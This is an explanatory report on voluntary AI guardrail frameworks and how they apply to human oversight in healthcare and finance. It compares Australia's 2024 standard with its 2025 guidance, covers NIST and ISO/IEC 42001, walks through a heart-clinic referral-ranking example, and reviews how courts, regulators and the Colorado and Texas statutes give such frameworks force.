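# Voluntary AI guardrail frameworks and human oversight in healthcare and finance

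## What voluntary AI frameworks, regulated sectors and human oversight are

A voluntary AI framework is a published set of practices for governing artificial intelligence that no law requires an organisation to follow. Governments and standards bodies write these frameworks for organisations of every kind. Most include much the same practices: making someone accountable for the AI, assessing its risks, testing it, keeping records, and keeping a person in control of what it does. Healthcare and finance differ from other sectors because hospitals and banks had binding rules long before AI frameworks existed, and those rules still apply when software does part of the work.

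For example, software in a radiology department may analyse each scan as it arrives, mark areas that resemble a tumour or a bleed, and move those patients up the queue. A radiologist then reads the scan and signs the report. A bank may use software to calculate a score from a loan applicant's income, debts and repayment history that estimates how likely the applicant is to repay. Banks commonly approve applications that score above one threshold, decline those below another, and leave the rest to a loan officer.

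### AI systems, developers and deployers

Both tools are AI systems under the current OECD definition, which the intergovernmental economic organisation's member countries agreed in 2023. The OECD's *What is AI?* defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can influence a physical or virtual environment. Its objectives may be explicit, as when a developer programs a target directly, or implicit in rules or training data.

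The definition is wide, and the OECD concedes that no clear line divides AI from other software. Optical character recognition, which turns a picture of a page into text, uses textbook AI methods, yet most people no longer think of it as AI. A bank's older credit scorecard may well fall inside the definition although nobody there calls it AI. According to the OECD, even a simple system can carry risk, though its safety may be easier to demonstrate.

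Systems also differ in autonomy, the degree to which they can learn or act without human involvement, and in adaptiveness, their capacity to keep changing once in use. For example, a scan tool that keeps learning may no longer behave as it did when the hospital tested it.

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) is a framework for examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the agency that supervises US national banks. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the term covers the same technologies as "artificial intelligence", and the framework deals with everyday matters such as credit decisions, payments and fraud detection. Elsewhere, "superintelligence" usually means AI far beyond human ability.

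Responsibility for an AI system usually falls to more than one organisation. The *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024), Australia's first framework of this kind, defines a developer as an organisation that designs, develops, tests and provides AI models or components. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system to provide a product or service, whether it uses the system itself or supplies it to others. The company that built the scan tool is a developer, and the hospital that bought it is a deployer, even if only hospital staff see the output. A bank that builds and uses its own scoring model is both a developer and a deployer.

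The distinction between developers and deployers matters because a deployer is responsible for a system that it may not fully understand. The hospital did not choose the training data and may never see it. Most Australian businesses that use AI are in the same position, which is why the department wrote the first version of its standard mainly for deployers. The output affects a third group, including patients and loan applicants, who seldom have any say in the choice of tool.

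### Two meanings of "guardrail"

In AI governance, including voluntary frameworks, a "guardrail" is an organisational practice or control that limits the harm an AI system can do. Software engineers use the word more narrowly, for a program that screens what users type or what the model produces and blocks, for example, a chatbot's answer about drug doses.

The Australian standard of 2024 contained ten guardrails, including enabling human control or intervention and keeping records that third parties could use to assess compliance. Neither of these is software, though software may help with both. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Terms and definitions* defines a related term, "risk control", as a process, policy, device, practice or other measure that maintains or changes a risk. A filter is one such measure, and for the scan tool it might reject images too blurred to analyse.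 The guardrails would include the hospital's rule that a radiologist reads every scan, and the appointment of a named person who answers for the tool.

The Australian Government's *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025) replaced the ten guardrails with six "essential practices", the last of which is to maintain human control.

### The ladder of obligation

Documents can set out nearly the same conduct but differ greatly in legal force. They range from those an organisation may ignore without legal consequences to those a court will enforce.

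At the bottom are ethical principles, which state values and leave each organisation to decide how to act on them. A prominent example is the OECD's 2019 Recommendation on AI, also known as the AI Principles. Its values include human oversight, but a hospital manager who accepts this value still has to decide who should check which scans.

A voluntary framework sets out tasks for putting values into practice. In the Australian Government's *Guidance for AI adoption*, the tasks include naming the people accountable for every AI system, keeping a register of each system's purpose, limitations and test results, and writing down which regulations apply and how the organisation will comply with them. An organisation does not break the law merely by skipping these tasks. The department said explicitly that the 2024 standard created no new legal obligations.

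The next level is the certifiable standard, whose requirements are precise enough for an outside auditor to check. ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to run its AI. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Introduction to the standard* describes it as the leading international standard on the subject. Certification is voluntary, although a customer may insist on it. It covers the management system, not the accuracy of any particular tool, so a certified hospital can still have a scan tool that misses tumours.

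Supervisory guidance comes from an authority that already has power over the organisation. In 2018 five US financial regulators issued a joint statement on what such guidance is. They explained, in the NCUA's *Agencies issue statement reaffirming role of supervisory guidance*, that it can set out their expectations and their general views on good practice, that it lacks the force of law, and that they take no enforcement action on the basis of it. (The NCUA is the National Credit Union Administration, one of the five.)

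A current example is the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three agencies issued jointly in April 2026. It concerns the quantitative models that banks rely on, and would cover a conventional loan-scoring tool but not generative AI or AI agents (systems that carry out a series of actions through other software). The agencies promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but add in a footnote that they may still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practice. The covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), asks the regional Reserve Banks to pass the text to banks and supervisory staff. Because supervisors receive it too, banks are unlikely to treat the guidance as optional, whatever its legal status.

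A regulation is a binding rule that an agency makes under powers granted by a legislature, and a breach can bring penalties. Most financial and health regulations bind firms. *Role of Supervisory Guidance*, a rule adopted by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), is unusual because it binds the regulator itself, confirming that the CFPB's guidance is not binding.

Statute, the law that a legislature passes, is at the top. The European Union's AI Act is the leading example, even after recent changes that ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, describes as a "watering down". South Korea's AI Basic Act is much less strict, while Japan has chosen voluntary guidance.

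Governments change how binding their demands are. The Australian department aligned the first nine of its 2024 guardrails with mandatory ones that the government was then considering for high-risk settings, and told organisations to read the standard as a sign of what future legislation might look like. The government then decided against mandatory guardrails of that kind. In November 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced binding safeguards and a regulator to enforce them, but these target frontier AI companies, the developers of the most capable models, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). Those companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls and report incidents quickly.

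That plan is not aimed at hospitals or banks that only deploy such a model. For Australian deployers, the voluntary guidance still applies alongside the law of their own sector. Existing regulators remain responsible for harms from AI in their own fields, as the government set out in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*.

### What makes a sector "regulated"

Every business is subject to some law. In Australia, negligence, privacy, consumer protection and anti-discrimination law all apply to the use of AI, and company directors must understand the risks of the AI they use and the laws that apply to it. A sector is regulated in a stronger sense when a public authority also decides who may work in it and monitors their work. The details differ by country, but the main features are similar.

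| Feature | In a hospital | In a bank |
|---|---|---|
| Licences | Doctors and nurses must register; in many countries the hospital needs a licence too | A firm needs a charter or licence to take deposits |
| Inspections | Inspectors visit wards and read case files | Examiners review loans, models and internal controls |
| Duties to individuals | Competent care, informed consent, confidentiality | Fair treatment, no unlawful discrimination, in many countries reasons for a refusal |
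| Record-keeping | A clinical record for each patient | A file for each loan and a trail for each transaction |
| Penalties | Damages, fines, loss of the right to practise | Fines, limits on business, loss of the licence |

These duties predate AI because the problems they address do too. A patient can rarely judge whether a diagnosis is correct, and may die if it is wrong. A bank lends money that belongs largely to its depositors, its failure can spread to other banks, and its lending decisions determine who can buy a house. Legislators did not want to rely on the provider's good sense in either case. The idea that a bank should check its mathematical models also predates the American guidance of April 2026, which replaced a letter that the Federal Reserve issued in April 2011.

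Existing duties generally apply to a service whatever technology delivers it. The Australian department gives the example of a diagnostic tool trained mainly on data about white men, which may miss disease in women and in patients who are not white. A hospital using the tool owes those patients the same duty of care even if a developer supplied it. The department also warns that opaque AI may be unsuitable where the law requires a reason for a decision. A bank subject to such a law cannot comply just by telling a rejected applicant that their score was low.

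The technique an AI system uses is a poor guide to how much control the system needs. An algorithm that suggests when a shop should reorder stock can do little more harm than delay a delivery. A very similar algorithm that ranks loan applicants can unlawfully deny credit to a whole group of people for years before anyone notices the pattern.

### The human check

Human oversight is the general duty to keep AI under the control of people who are prepared and able to intervene. Nearly all these instruments include this safeguard, from the OECD's principles to the OCC's framework, under which a bank may class its uses of AI partly by how closely people oversee them. A person may approve each output before it takes effect, or may watch a system that acts by default and step in when something goes wrong.

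Human oversight appeals to regulated sectors because it relies on professionals who are already accountable. A radiologist has a licence, years of training and a professional duty to the patient, so as long as a radiologist signs the report, the hospital can fit an AI tool into its existing obligations with little change. A loan officer plays a similar role at a bank.

But the value of this oversight depends on which cases reach these people and how the software presents them. When the scan tool misses a tumour, it leaves the image unmarked and sends it to the back of the queue, and the radiologist has to find the tumour unaided. When the loan tool scores a sound applicant below the lower threshold, the file never reaches a loan officer. The hospital and the bank could both truthfully report that they have human oversight. But their duties to the patient and the applicant require more than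 having a person somewhere in the process, and a breach of those duties can lead to the loss of a life or a home. Is a voluntary framework that relies on a human check enough for these sectors?

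## How a voluntary guardrail framework is built

Whether a voluntary framework is enough for a hospital or a bank depends first on what it contains. The same framework has to cover hospitals, banks and shops with chatbots, so it mostly describes processes that any organisation can carry out and leaves each one to settle the details. Australia's framework is a good example because the government published two editions about 13 months apart, and comparing them shows which details the government decided it could drop.

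### From ten guardrails to six practices

The Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources published in September 2024, divides its ten guardrails into 116 numbered items. The Guidance for AI Adoption followed in October 2025, with six practices and 74 numbered items in its full version, though many of these items have several parts. The National AI Centre, the government body that developed both, collected feedback between the two releases. According to the Australian Government, technical experts and organisations with more AI experience valued the standard as a benchmark for their own practice, but most of industry wanted shorter and more practical advice.

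The new guidance comes in two lengths. A "foundations" version for beginners and low-risk uses has 10 pages, and an "implementation" version for complex or higher-risk uses has 53, by the count in the Actuaries Institute's *Understanding Australia's AI6*, a commentary from the Australian actuaries' professional body. The government maintains that the longer version incorporates every practice in the 2024 standard. It published a crosswalk, a table matching old items to new ones, which gives roughly this picture:

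| Practice in 2025 | Where most of it came from in 2024 |
|---|---|
| 1. Decide who is accountable | Guardrail 1 (accountability) and much of guardrail 5 (human control) |
| 2. Understand impacts and plan accordingly | Guardrails 7 (challenging outcomes) and 10 (engaging stakeholders) |
| 3. Measure and manage risks | Guardrail 2 (risk management) |
| 4. Share essential information | Guardrails 6 (informing users), 8 (supply chain) and 9 (records) |
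| 5. Test and monitor | Guardrails 3 (data and security) and 4 (testing), with the planning of oversight from guardrail 5 |
| 6. Maintain human control | One item each from guardrails 1 and 9; the rest has no listed source |

Guardrail 5, in the last row, dealt with human control, but the crosswalk maps none of its items to the practice called "Maintain human control". The overseer's competence, resources and authority are now under practice 1, and planning oversight before a system goes live is under practice 5. A manager who reads only "Maintain human control" will therefore miss much of the framework's advice on the subject. The crosswalk is also not fully reliable, since several of its references, such as 2.4.2 and 3.5.2, are to items that do not exist in the published guidance.

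Most of what the 2025 guidance dropped from the 2024 edition was detail. In 2024 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources told organisations to write "specific, objective and verifiable" acceptance criteria, which are the conditions a system must meet before they deploy it. It also told them to link each criterion to an identified harm, include a threshold, and record why they thought the criterion adequate. The 2025 guidance calls only for "clear acceptance criteria" that reflect the intended use, context and risks. Both editions let an organisation decide whether a system needs regular audits, but only the 2024 edition ruled out having the system's developers lead them.

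The 2024 standard also named over-reliance on AI outputs as a key risk that may change as users become familiar with a system. No numbered item in the new implementation version mentions over-reliance, although the foundations version does.

The new guidance has no equivalent of the old standard's four extended examples. One of these showed readers how to turn a supplier's accuracy rate into a number of people, using a fictional retailer that considered facial recognition to catch shoplifters. The supplier claimed 99% accuracy, but the retailer calculated that the system could misidentify three of its 300 daily visitors. The retailer dropped the idea after staff asked whether the system was equally accurate for everyone and learned that accuracy fell to 95% for particular racial groups.

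The earlier audience was mainly deployers, but the new edition is also meant for developers and uses the label "DEV" to mark items particularly relevant to them. Some of these items, such as testing whether a general-purpose model could help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons, are well beyond what a hospital could do itself. A deployer can use those mainly as questions for its supplier.

### The working parts

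The first step is to decide what counts as AI. The National AI Centre's *AI Policy* (2025), a template for organisations to adapt, covers AI that they build, buy or receive inside a larger software package. It excludes spreadsheet formulas, "if–then" macros and traditional dashboards. This saves a lot of paperwork, but it means the policy applies when a clinic ranks patients with a machine-learning model and not when it uses a fixed points formula in a spreadsheet, although a wrong ranking may harm a patient equally in either case.

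The organisation then works out whether it is a developer, a deployer or both, and agrees with its suppliers on who will monitor performance, intervene and deal with faults. It names people inside the organisation to be accountable for each system, testing, third-party tools and complaints. It has to define the skills and authority each person needs and provide the resources. The 2024 standard added that leaders cannot delegate or outsource this accountability.

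An impact assessment starts with the organisation asking the people a system may affect about its benefits and harms, with particular attention to vulnerable groups. The organisation also records any use in which the system makes or influences a decision about a person. According to the government's glossary, an impact assessment focuses more on people and society than a risk assessment does, and usually doesn't estimate likelihood in detail. A risk assessment gives more weight to financial, reputational and legal consequences for the organisation. In practice the two overlap, because the organisation uses the risk assessment to estimate the severity and likelihood of harms it found in the impact assessment. It also has to consider the consequences of not deploying the system.

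Few organisations could examine every tool this closely, so they begin with triage. The National AI Centre's *AI screening questions* (2026) contains yes-or-no questions about whether a system produces decisions with a legal or significant effect on an individual, uses personal information, operates opaquely, or makes decisions without meaningful human oversight. Under this guidance, an organisation that answers no to every question follows its standard procedures, and a single yes means that the use may need closer governance. The rule is easy to apply but crude, because a chatbot that confirms customers' contact details and a model that decides home loans can both get a yes for using personal information, and only the full risk assessment will distinguish them.

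For each risk it identifies, the organisation chooses whether to avoid it, transfer it, accept it or reduce it with controls. It records the choice in a treatment plan and assesses the risk again once the controls are in place. It also plans for the risks that remain, including how it will recover if one occurs. It reports serious incidents to the relevant regulators, the public or both within a "reasonable timeframe", which the guidance does not define in days.

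The AI register brings these results together. The National AI Centre's *AI systems register template* (2025) has fields for a system's owner, source, purpose and status (pilot, in operation or retired). Its *AI register template* (2026) includes the screening result (normal, elevated or unacceptable) and a field for known limitations and prohibited uses, with "Not for medical advice" among the examples. A full entry also contains the acceptance criteria, test results and review dates, so the register is the natural place for an auditor to start.

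Testing comes before deployment. If the developer has already tested the system, the deployer requests the methods and results and checks them against its own criteria. The accountable person then authorises deployment in writing, with reasons. Monitoring follows launch because a system's behaviour can change when its developer retrains it or when the cases it receives begin to differ from those in the tests.

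People affected by a system need a way to question its outputs, and staff who receive complaints must be able to start redress when the organisation owes it. The organisation also looks for patterns across complaints, because a fault that looks like one patient's bad luck may affect hundreds.

The framework includes decommissioning, which the 2024 standard barely covered. The organisation decides in advance what would make it shut a system down, who would oversee the shutdown and which records to keep. It also maintains another way of doing any critical task, which is just as useful during a two-hour outage.

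### What "maintain human control" requires

The implementation version has four items on human control. Item 6.1.1 is to "maintain operational accountability, capability and human oversight" throughout a system's life. The 2024 version of this item had "meaningful human oversight"; the word "meaningful" now appears in the practice's summary line but not in the item. Item 6.1.2 calls for mechanisms that enable "human control and intervention" while the system operates. Item 6.1.3 extends this to systemic risks and emerging capabilities, with measures such as a pause or limits on the tools a system can use. Item 6.1.4 calls for "appropriate training" for anyone who oversees or uses a system, covering its capabilities, limitations and failure modes, and when to intervene.

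Items 6.1.2 and 6.1.3 are labelled for developers, so only two items are directly addressed to a hospital that buys its software: maintaining oversight and training people.

None of the four items contains a number. They set no ratio of reviewers to AI outputs, no minimum review time and no share of the system's errors that a reviewer should catch, and they don't require the hospital to set these figures itself. The training item comes closest to a test of competence, but a slide presentation and a week of supervised practice could both count as "appropriate".

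The short version for beginners is more definite in one respect. In it, the Australian Government advises matching oversight to a system's autonomy and to the stakes, which could mean automated monitoring for low-stakes uses and "mandatory human review for high-stakes decisions". It also says an overseer should be able to pause the system, override it, roll it back or shut it down. The government directs organisations with high-risk uses to the longer version, but the numbered items there do not include the suggestion about mandatory review.

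It is reasonable for the new guidance not to set a review time, because a time that is sensible for a stock-ordering tool would be reckless for cancer scans. But it could still direct each organisation to choose a figure and justify it, as the 2024 standard did for acceptance criteria. The Actuaries Institute, which supports the guidance, notes that people who are not given enough time to review things probably won't review them.

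### The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001

The Australian framework draws on two older documents that are structured quite differently. One is the *AI Risk Management Framework* (*AI RMF 1.0*, 2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. It is voluntary and written for any sector and any use. Its core consists of four functions. "Govern" covers policies, roles and culture across the organisation. For a particular system, an organisation works out the context and what could go wrong ("map"), assesses those risks ("measure") and decides what to do about them ("manage").

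Each function breaks down into categories and subcategories that describe outcomes. Under Govern 3.2, for example, policies define and differentiate the roles of people who work with AI systems and those who oversee them. A bank decides for itself how to achieve this. An organisation can adopt as much of the framework as suits it, and there is no pass mark. According to the independent guide *NIST AI RMF* (2026), no certificate exists, and organisations that publish accounts of how they apply the framework do so without outside validation.

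NIST adds detail through profiles, which adapt the framework to a technology or setting. It released one for generative AI in July 2024. In April 2026 it issued a concept note, which is only a plan, for a profile on critical infrastructure. In US policy, critical infrastructure includes healthcare and financial services, so the profile may eventually give hospitals and banks more specific practices. NIST has also drafted a Cyber AI Profile, but it belongs to the separate Cybersecurity Framework.

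Version 1.0 of the AI framework, from January 2023, is still current, but NIST has announced a revision on its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. This is partly because the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. A voluntary framework can evidently change with the government that sponsors it, and an organisation that has copied its wording into internal policy will have to decide whether to adopt the changes.

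ISO/IEC 42001, still in its 2023 edition, is narrower and stricter. It covers the management system around AI, and an organisation that wants a certificate must meet all of its requirements. The organisation has to set objectives, assess risks, make sure staff are competent, audit itself, submit the results to senior management and correct what goes wrong. An outside auditor then looks for evidence that the organisation follows this cycle. The standard also has an annex of controls, and the organisation writes a "statement of applicability" that lists the controls it uses and explains why it left any out.

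The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 overlap considerably. NIST's own crosswalk matches Govern 3.2 with parts of ISO/IEC 42001 that include objectives for the responsible use of AI. But a hospital's claim to follow the NIST framework could mean anything from a full programme to one workshop, whereas a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 means that an auditor found a functioning management system. A hospital can make the claim or hold the certificate without anyone having measured how often its staff catch the software's mistakes.

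Australia's guidance takes the idea of an AI management system from ISO/IEC 42001, including the process of finding deficiencies, identifying their root causes and taking corrective action. But like the NIST framework, it offers no certification.

### An example: ranking specialist referrals

Suppose a hospital's heart clinic receives 400 referral letters a week from family doctors. Until now, a specialist nurse has sorted them into urgent and routine. The hospital buys an AI tool that reads each letter and ranks the patients by urgency, and the hospital decides to follow the implementation version of the Australian guidance.

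Under practice 1, the hospital produces a statement of accountability, supported by its AI policy and its contract with the supplier. The hospital is the deployer, although it may take on some of a developer's role if it has the tool retrained on its own records. It names the head of outpatient services as the accountable person and lists the health and privacy laws that apply. The guidance requires the hospital to define her authority but does not prescribe how far it should extend, so the hospital must decide, for example, whether she can switch the tool off herself or needs approval from a committee that meets monthly.

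The next document is an impact assessment. The most obvious harm is that the tool ranks a patient with a dangerous condition too low. The hospital might also find that the tool does worse when letters are short, or when women's symptoms differ from those common in the training data. And because the clinic has a fixed number of appointments, every patient who moves up the list pushes others down. Under Practice 2, the hospital also sets up a complaints procedure. It decides whom to consult, whether a patient or family doctor may ask for a person to rank a referral again, and how quickly the clinic must answer.

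The hospital answers yes to at least two of the screening questions under practice 3, because the ranking significantly affects individuals and the tool processes health information. It records the result as elevated and carries out a full risk assessment, which must also consider the risk of not using the tool. For example, letters may now wait nine days before anyone opens them. The treatment plan may include a rule that letters containing certain phrases, such as "chest pain at rest", always go to the nurse. The hospital has to decide for itself how many misranked patients would make the risk unacceptable.

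For practice 4, the hospital writes an entry in the AI register and a notice for patients. It might state in the entry that the tool is for adults only and that nobody may use it to reject a referral. The hospital also decides how much to tell patients. This affects complaints, because patients who do not know that software ranked their referral have little reason to question the ranking. The law may settle part of this decision, since transparency provisions for some automated decisions take effect in Australian privacy law on 10 December 2026. The hospital must work out whether they cover its tool. It also asks the supplier for technical information, some of which the supplier may withhold as commercially sensitive.

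Practice 5 produces a test report, a signed authorisation and a monitoring plan. The hospital could test the tool on old letters that specialists have already graded. If 40 of the 400 letters in a typical week are urgent, and the tool recognises 38 of them and makes no other mistakes, its overall accuracy is 99.5%, but it leaves two urgent patients a week in the routine queue, or about a hundred a year. The hospital could truthfully report either figure. Under the guidance, it chooses the measure, the threshold, the sample size and which groups of patients to examine separately.

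Practice 6 calls for an oversight procedure, training records, a fallback plan and criteria for retiring the tool. The hospital's most important choice here is probably which letters the nurse will still read. If she reads only those the tool ranks as urgent, she will never see the two it missed. If she reads all 400 at three minutes each, she needs 20 hours a week, and much of the time the tool was supposed to save is gone. She could instead read every urgent letter and a sample of the routine ones. The fallback plan also depends on this choice, because a nurse who no longer sorts letters may be slow at it when the tool fails.

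The hospital could adopt any of these arrangements and still complete every document in the framework. An outsider who checked only that the documents exist could not tell whether a clinic finds its two missed patients each week.

### General wording and specific wording

General wording lets one framework serve both this clinic and an online shop. It also lasts, since "appropriate training" will still make sense when the software changes. But two people can read the same item, do very different things and both believe they have complied.

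Specific wording makes it easier for an outsider to check compliance, but it fits fewer cases. Australia's 2024 standard was more specific than the later guidance, and its link to the proposed mandatory guardrails suggested that every item would become law. The Actuaries Institute objected that regulators could not have turned the standard into a mandate line by line. It prefers the guidance because organisations can now adapt or ignore whatever does not make sense for them. That freedom is valuable for a pricing model at an insurer with experienced actuaries, but a patient in a hospital's routine queue has more reason to worry about which items the hospital ignored.

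More detail also makes guidance harder to apply. *Harmonizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy et al., 2025), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, condensed more than 7,000 recommended practices from 52 reports into a single framework because few organisations had the resources to work through them all. CSET researchers later acknowledged that even the condensed approach is probably still too burdensome for small and medium-sized firms, which may then give up on AI or adopt it without adequate safeguards.

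Australian survey results are consistent with this. In the 2025 Responsible AI Index, which the Australian Government cites in its guidance, 78% of respondents agreed with statements about ethical AI, but only 29% had implemented the relevant practices. Confidence had fallen among organisations with 20 to 99 employees. The detailed ten-guardrail standard had been available for almost a year when the index came out in August 2025, so detailed advice had not been enough to close the gap. It is not possible to tell from these figures whether shorter advice will do better.

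The 2024 acceptance criteria offered a way to avoid part of this trade-off. The department told each organisation, whether a shop or a hospital, to choose its own threshold for acceptable error rates, connect it to a particular harm and write down the reasons. The wording fitted any organisation, but an auditor could still compare the threshold with the test results and judge the reasons.

Neither edition applies this method to the human reviewer, but the heart clinic could. Its oversight procedure could require a nurse to read every letter the tool ranks as routine within two working days, and someone to slip in a few old urgent letters each month to see how many she catches. An inspector could check both commitments in an afternoon, but would have much less to check if the procedure said only "maintain human oversight."

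## What gives a voluntary framework force, and how to judge whether it is enough

An inspector could check the heart clinic's oversight procedure in an afternoon, but nobody is required to send one. Voluntary frameworks still often gain more force in practice than their publishers gave them, because regulators, customers and courts need a description of good practice and can use a published framework instead of writing their own.

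### How a voluntary text comes to bind

Regulators can point to a framework without making it a rule. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which US state insurance regulators coordinate, did this in its December 2023 model bulletin on AI. The commissioners expect every insurer to have a written programme for governing AI, and they let insurers base it on the NIST framework. More than twenty states have adopted the bulletin. An insurer may take another approach, but it will probably have more to explain when an examiner asks for its documents.

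A customer can go further because it can refuse to buy. Microsoft's data-protection programme for suppliers, for example, has asked for ISO/IEC 42001 certification from some suppliers whose AI has sensitive uses. Those suppliers need the certification to keep Microsoft's business. But a contract protects the parties that sign it, which do not include patients or loan applicants. The law may also limit what the parties can agree to. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), Colorado's newest AI law voids clauses that indemnify a party for its own discriminatory acts involving automated decisions. A lender there could not make its software supplier pay for the lender's own discrimination.

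Accreditors have similar leverage over hospitals. Most American hospitals use accreditation to qualify for payment from the federal Medicare programme, so they take an accreditor's advice seriously even when it is optional. The Joint Commission, the largest accreditor, published voluntary AI guidance with an industry coalition in September 2025. If it made that guidance a condition of accreditation, few hospitals could afford to decline.

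Courts can consider voluntary standards in negligence cases. A patient who sues a hospital has to show that it failed to take reasonable care, and a published standard is evidence of what careful hospitals do. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), a young man lost a leg after hospital staff failed to act on signs that his plaster cast was cutting off the circulation. The Supreme Court of Illinois let the jury consider a hospital accreditor's voluntary standards, along with state licensing rules and the hospital's own bylaws, but none of these was decisive alone. A lawyer could try to use an AI framework in the same way. Following common practice is not a complete defence. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held a tugboat company liable for having no working radios, although tug owners did not generally supply them.

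A firm can also create an obligation for itself by advertising that it follows a voluntary framework. Privacy Shield was a voluntary scheme in which American companies promised to protect Europeans' personal data. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission found that the political data firm Cambridge Analytica had deceived consumers by claiming to participate after its certification had lapsed. A software supplier that falsely advertises conformity with an AI framework runs the same kind of risk. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources reported that a Treasury review found consumer law protects buyers of AI products as strongly as buyers of traditional goods. The risk of liability for false claims gives firms a reason to be honest, but also a reason to avoid mentioning a framework at all.

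### Statutory defences in Colorado and Texas

Legislators can directly reward firms that follow a framework by giving them some protection in court. The best-known attempt, Colorado's AI Act of 2024, required deployers to use reasonable care when AI contributed to important decisions about consumers. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that a deployer could demonstrate this care by maintaining a risk-management programme consistent with the NIST framework. Following the voluntary framework would have become the most obvious way for a bank in Denver to obey the law.

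Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law without that protection on 14 May 2026, about six weeks before the original was due to take effect. The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions. It requires transparency and documentation, and gives consumers certain rights. It applies from 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

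The legislature dropped the duty of reasonable care, the annual impact assessments and the compulsory risk-management programme. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* notes that it also dropped the affirmative defences. A defence against breaching the duty of care would be of little use without that duty. Existing anti-discrimination law still applies, and the new act contains special accommodations for insurers, creditors and organisations covered by the federal health privacy law.

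Texas took a different approach in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. A company can escape liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised risk-management framework. It can also escape liability if it discovers the violation through testing, outside feedback or following state agencies' guidelines.

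The Texas defence is narrow. The act mainly bans intentional misconduct, such as deploying AI to discriminate unlawfully, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. A hospital that carelessly uses a tool that misses tumours in women probably hasn't violated the act, so it wouldn't need the defence. The defence also doesn't protect the hospital from a patient's negligence claim.

A statutory defence gives a firm a good reason to adopt a framework, but only while the statute lasts. A company that built its programme around Colorado's 2024 act lost the legal benefit before it could use it.

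### Australia's mandatory guardrails

Australia considered the more direct step of turning most of its voluntary framework into law. On 5 September 2024 the government released ten voluntary guardrails and proposed mandatory ones for high-risk settings. Newcomb, Horder and colleagues (2024) called the two sets "very similar" in *Australian Government proposes package of AI reforms*, but organisations could apply the voluntary set at any level of risk. The main difference was in the tenth guardrail. The voluntary version called for engagement with stakeholders, while the mandatory version would have required a conformity assessment, a formal check that the organisation met the other nine.

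The Australian Government's reason was that its consultations had shown the regulatory system was "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI, according to the summary of its proposals paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*. Under the proposal, whether a use was high-risk would depend on how badly it could affect things such as people's health, safety, rights or legal position. Medical and lending decisions were natural candidates. The government offered three ways to legislate: amend existing laws one by one, pass a framework law to coordinate the amendments, or write a separate AI act. Consultation lasted four weeks. *Taking responsibility* (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024) records that the government had published 275 submissions by 17 October.

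No bill followed. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, recommended a much stricter test for mandatory guardrails. It wanted them only where existing regulation could not deal with a harm and new technology-neutral rules were not possible, according to techpartner.news' *Productivity Commission calls for less regulation to drive AI adoption*. A week later The Policymaker's *Making AI safe, responsible and productive for Australia* (2025) argued the opposite, that delay could expose people and institutions to significant harm.

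The Commission's view largely prevailed. On 2 December 2025 the government released its National AI Plan, under which there would be no standalone AI act and no mandatory guardrails (MinterEllison, *Australia introduces a national AI plan*). Some reports described the guardrails as "on hold" (including Johnson, 2025, *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*), but the effect on a hospital or bank was the same.

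In the plan's safety chapter, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources gave several reasons for relying on existing law. Most Australian law is technology-neutral, so it already applies to AI. Regulators know their sectors and can respond to particular harms as they appear. Businesses were often unsure who would be liable when they used AI, and the government thought clarifying current law could help. It also promised an AI Safety Institute to advise regulators, and said it would "not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation proved necessary. The Productivity Commission supported this approach in its final report, dated eight days after the plan. Its *Harnessing data and digital technology* summary states that governments should introduce technology-specific rules only as a last resort.

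Critics doubted that existing laws were enough. Greens senator David Shoebridge called the government's position "glib assurances", according to Australian Mining Review's *Federal Government's AI plan 'abandons' safety guardrails*. QOSHE's *Australia's national plan says existing laws are enough to regulate AI* (2025) reports that some experts found the plan short of specifics and measurable targets. ADM+S's *Australia's official plan for AI safety* notes that the government had also scrapped its proposal for an advisory body of AI experts. In *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?* (2025), the legal scholars Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall called the decision a "major reversal" but thought avoiding large legal changes made sense given the plan's main goal.

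The reversal is hard to assess because the government did not explain it fully. Only 15 months earlier it had called the regulatory system unfit for purpose, yet in the plan's safety chapter it neither mentioned the guardrails nor said which of the 2024 findings were wrong. A finished review of consumer law had identified only minor points to clarify, but the plan described a review of healthcare legislation as still in progress. The government therefore dropped the general guardrails before it knew whether they would have filled gaps in health law.

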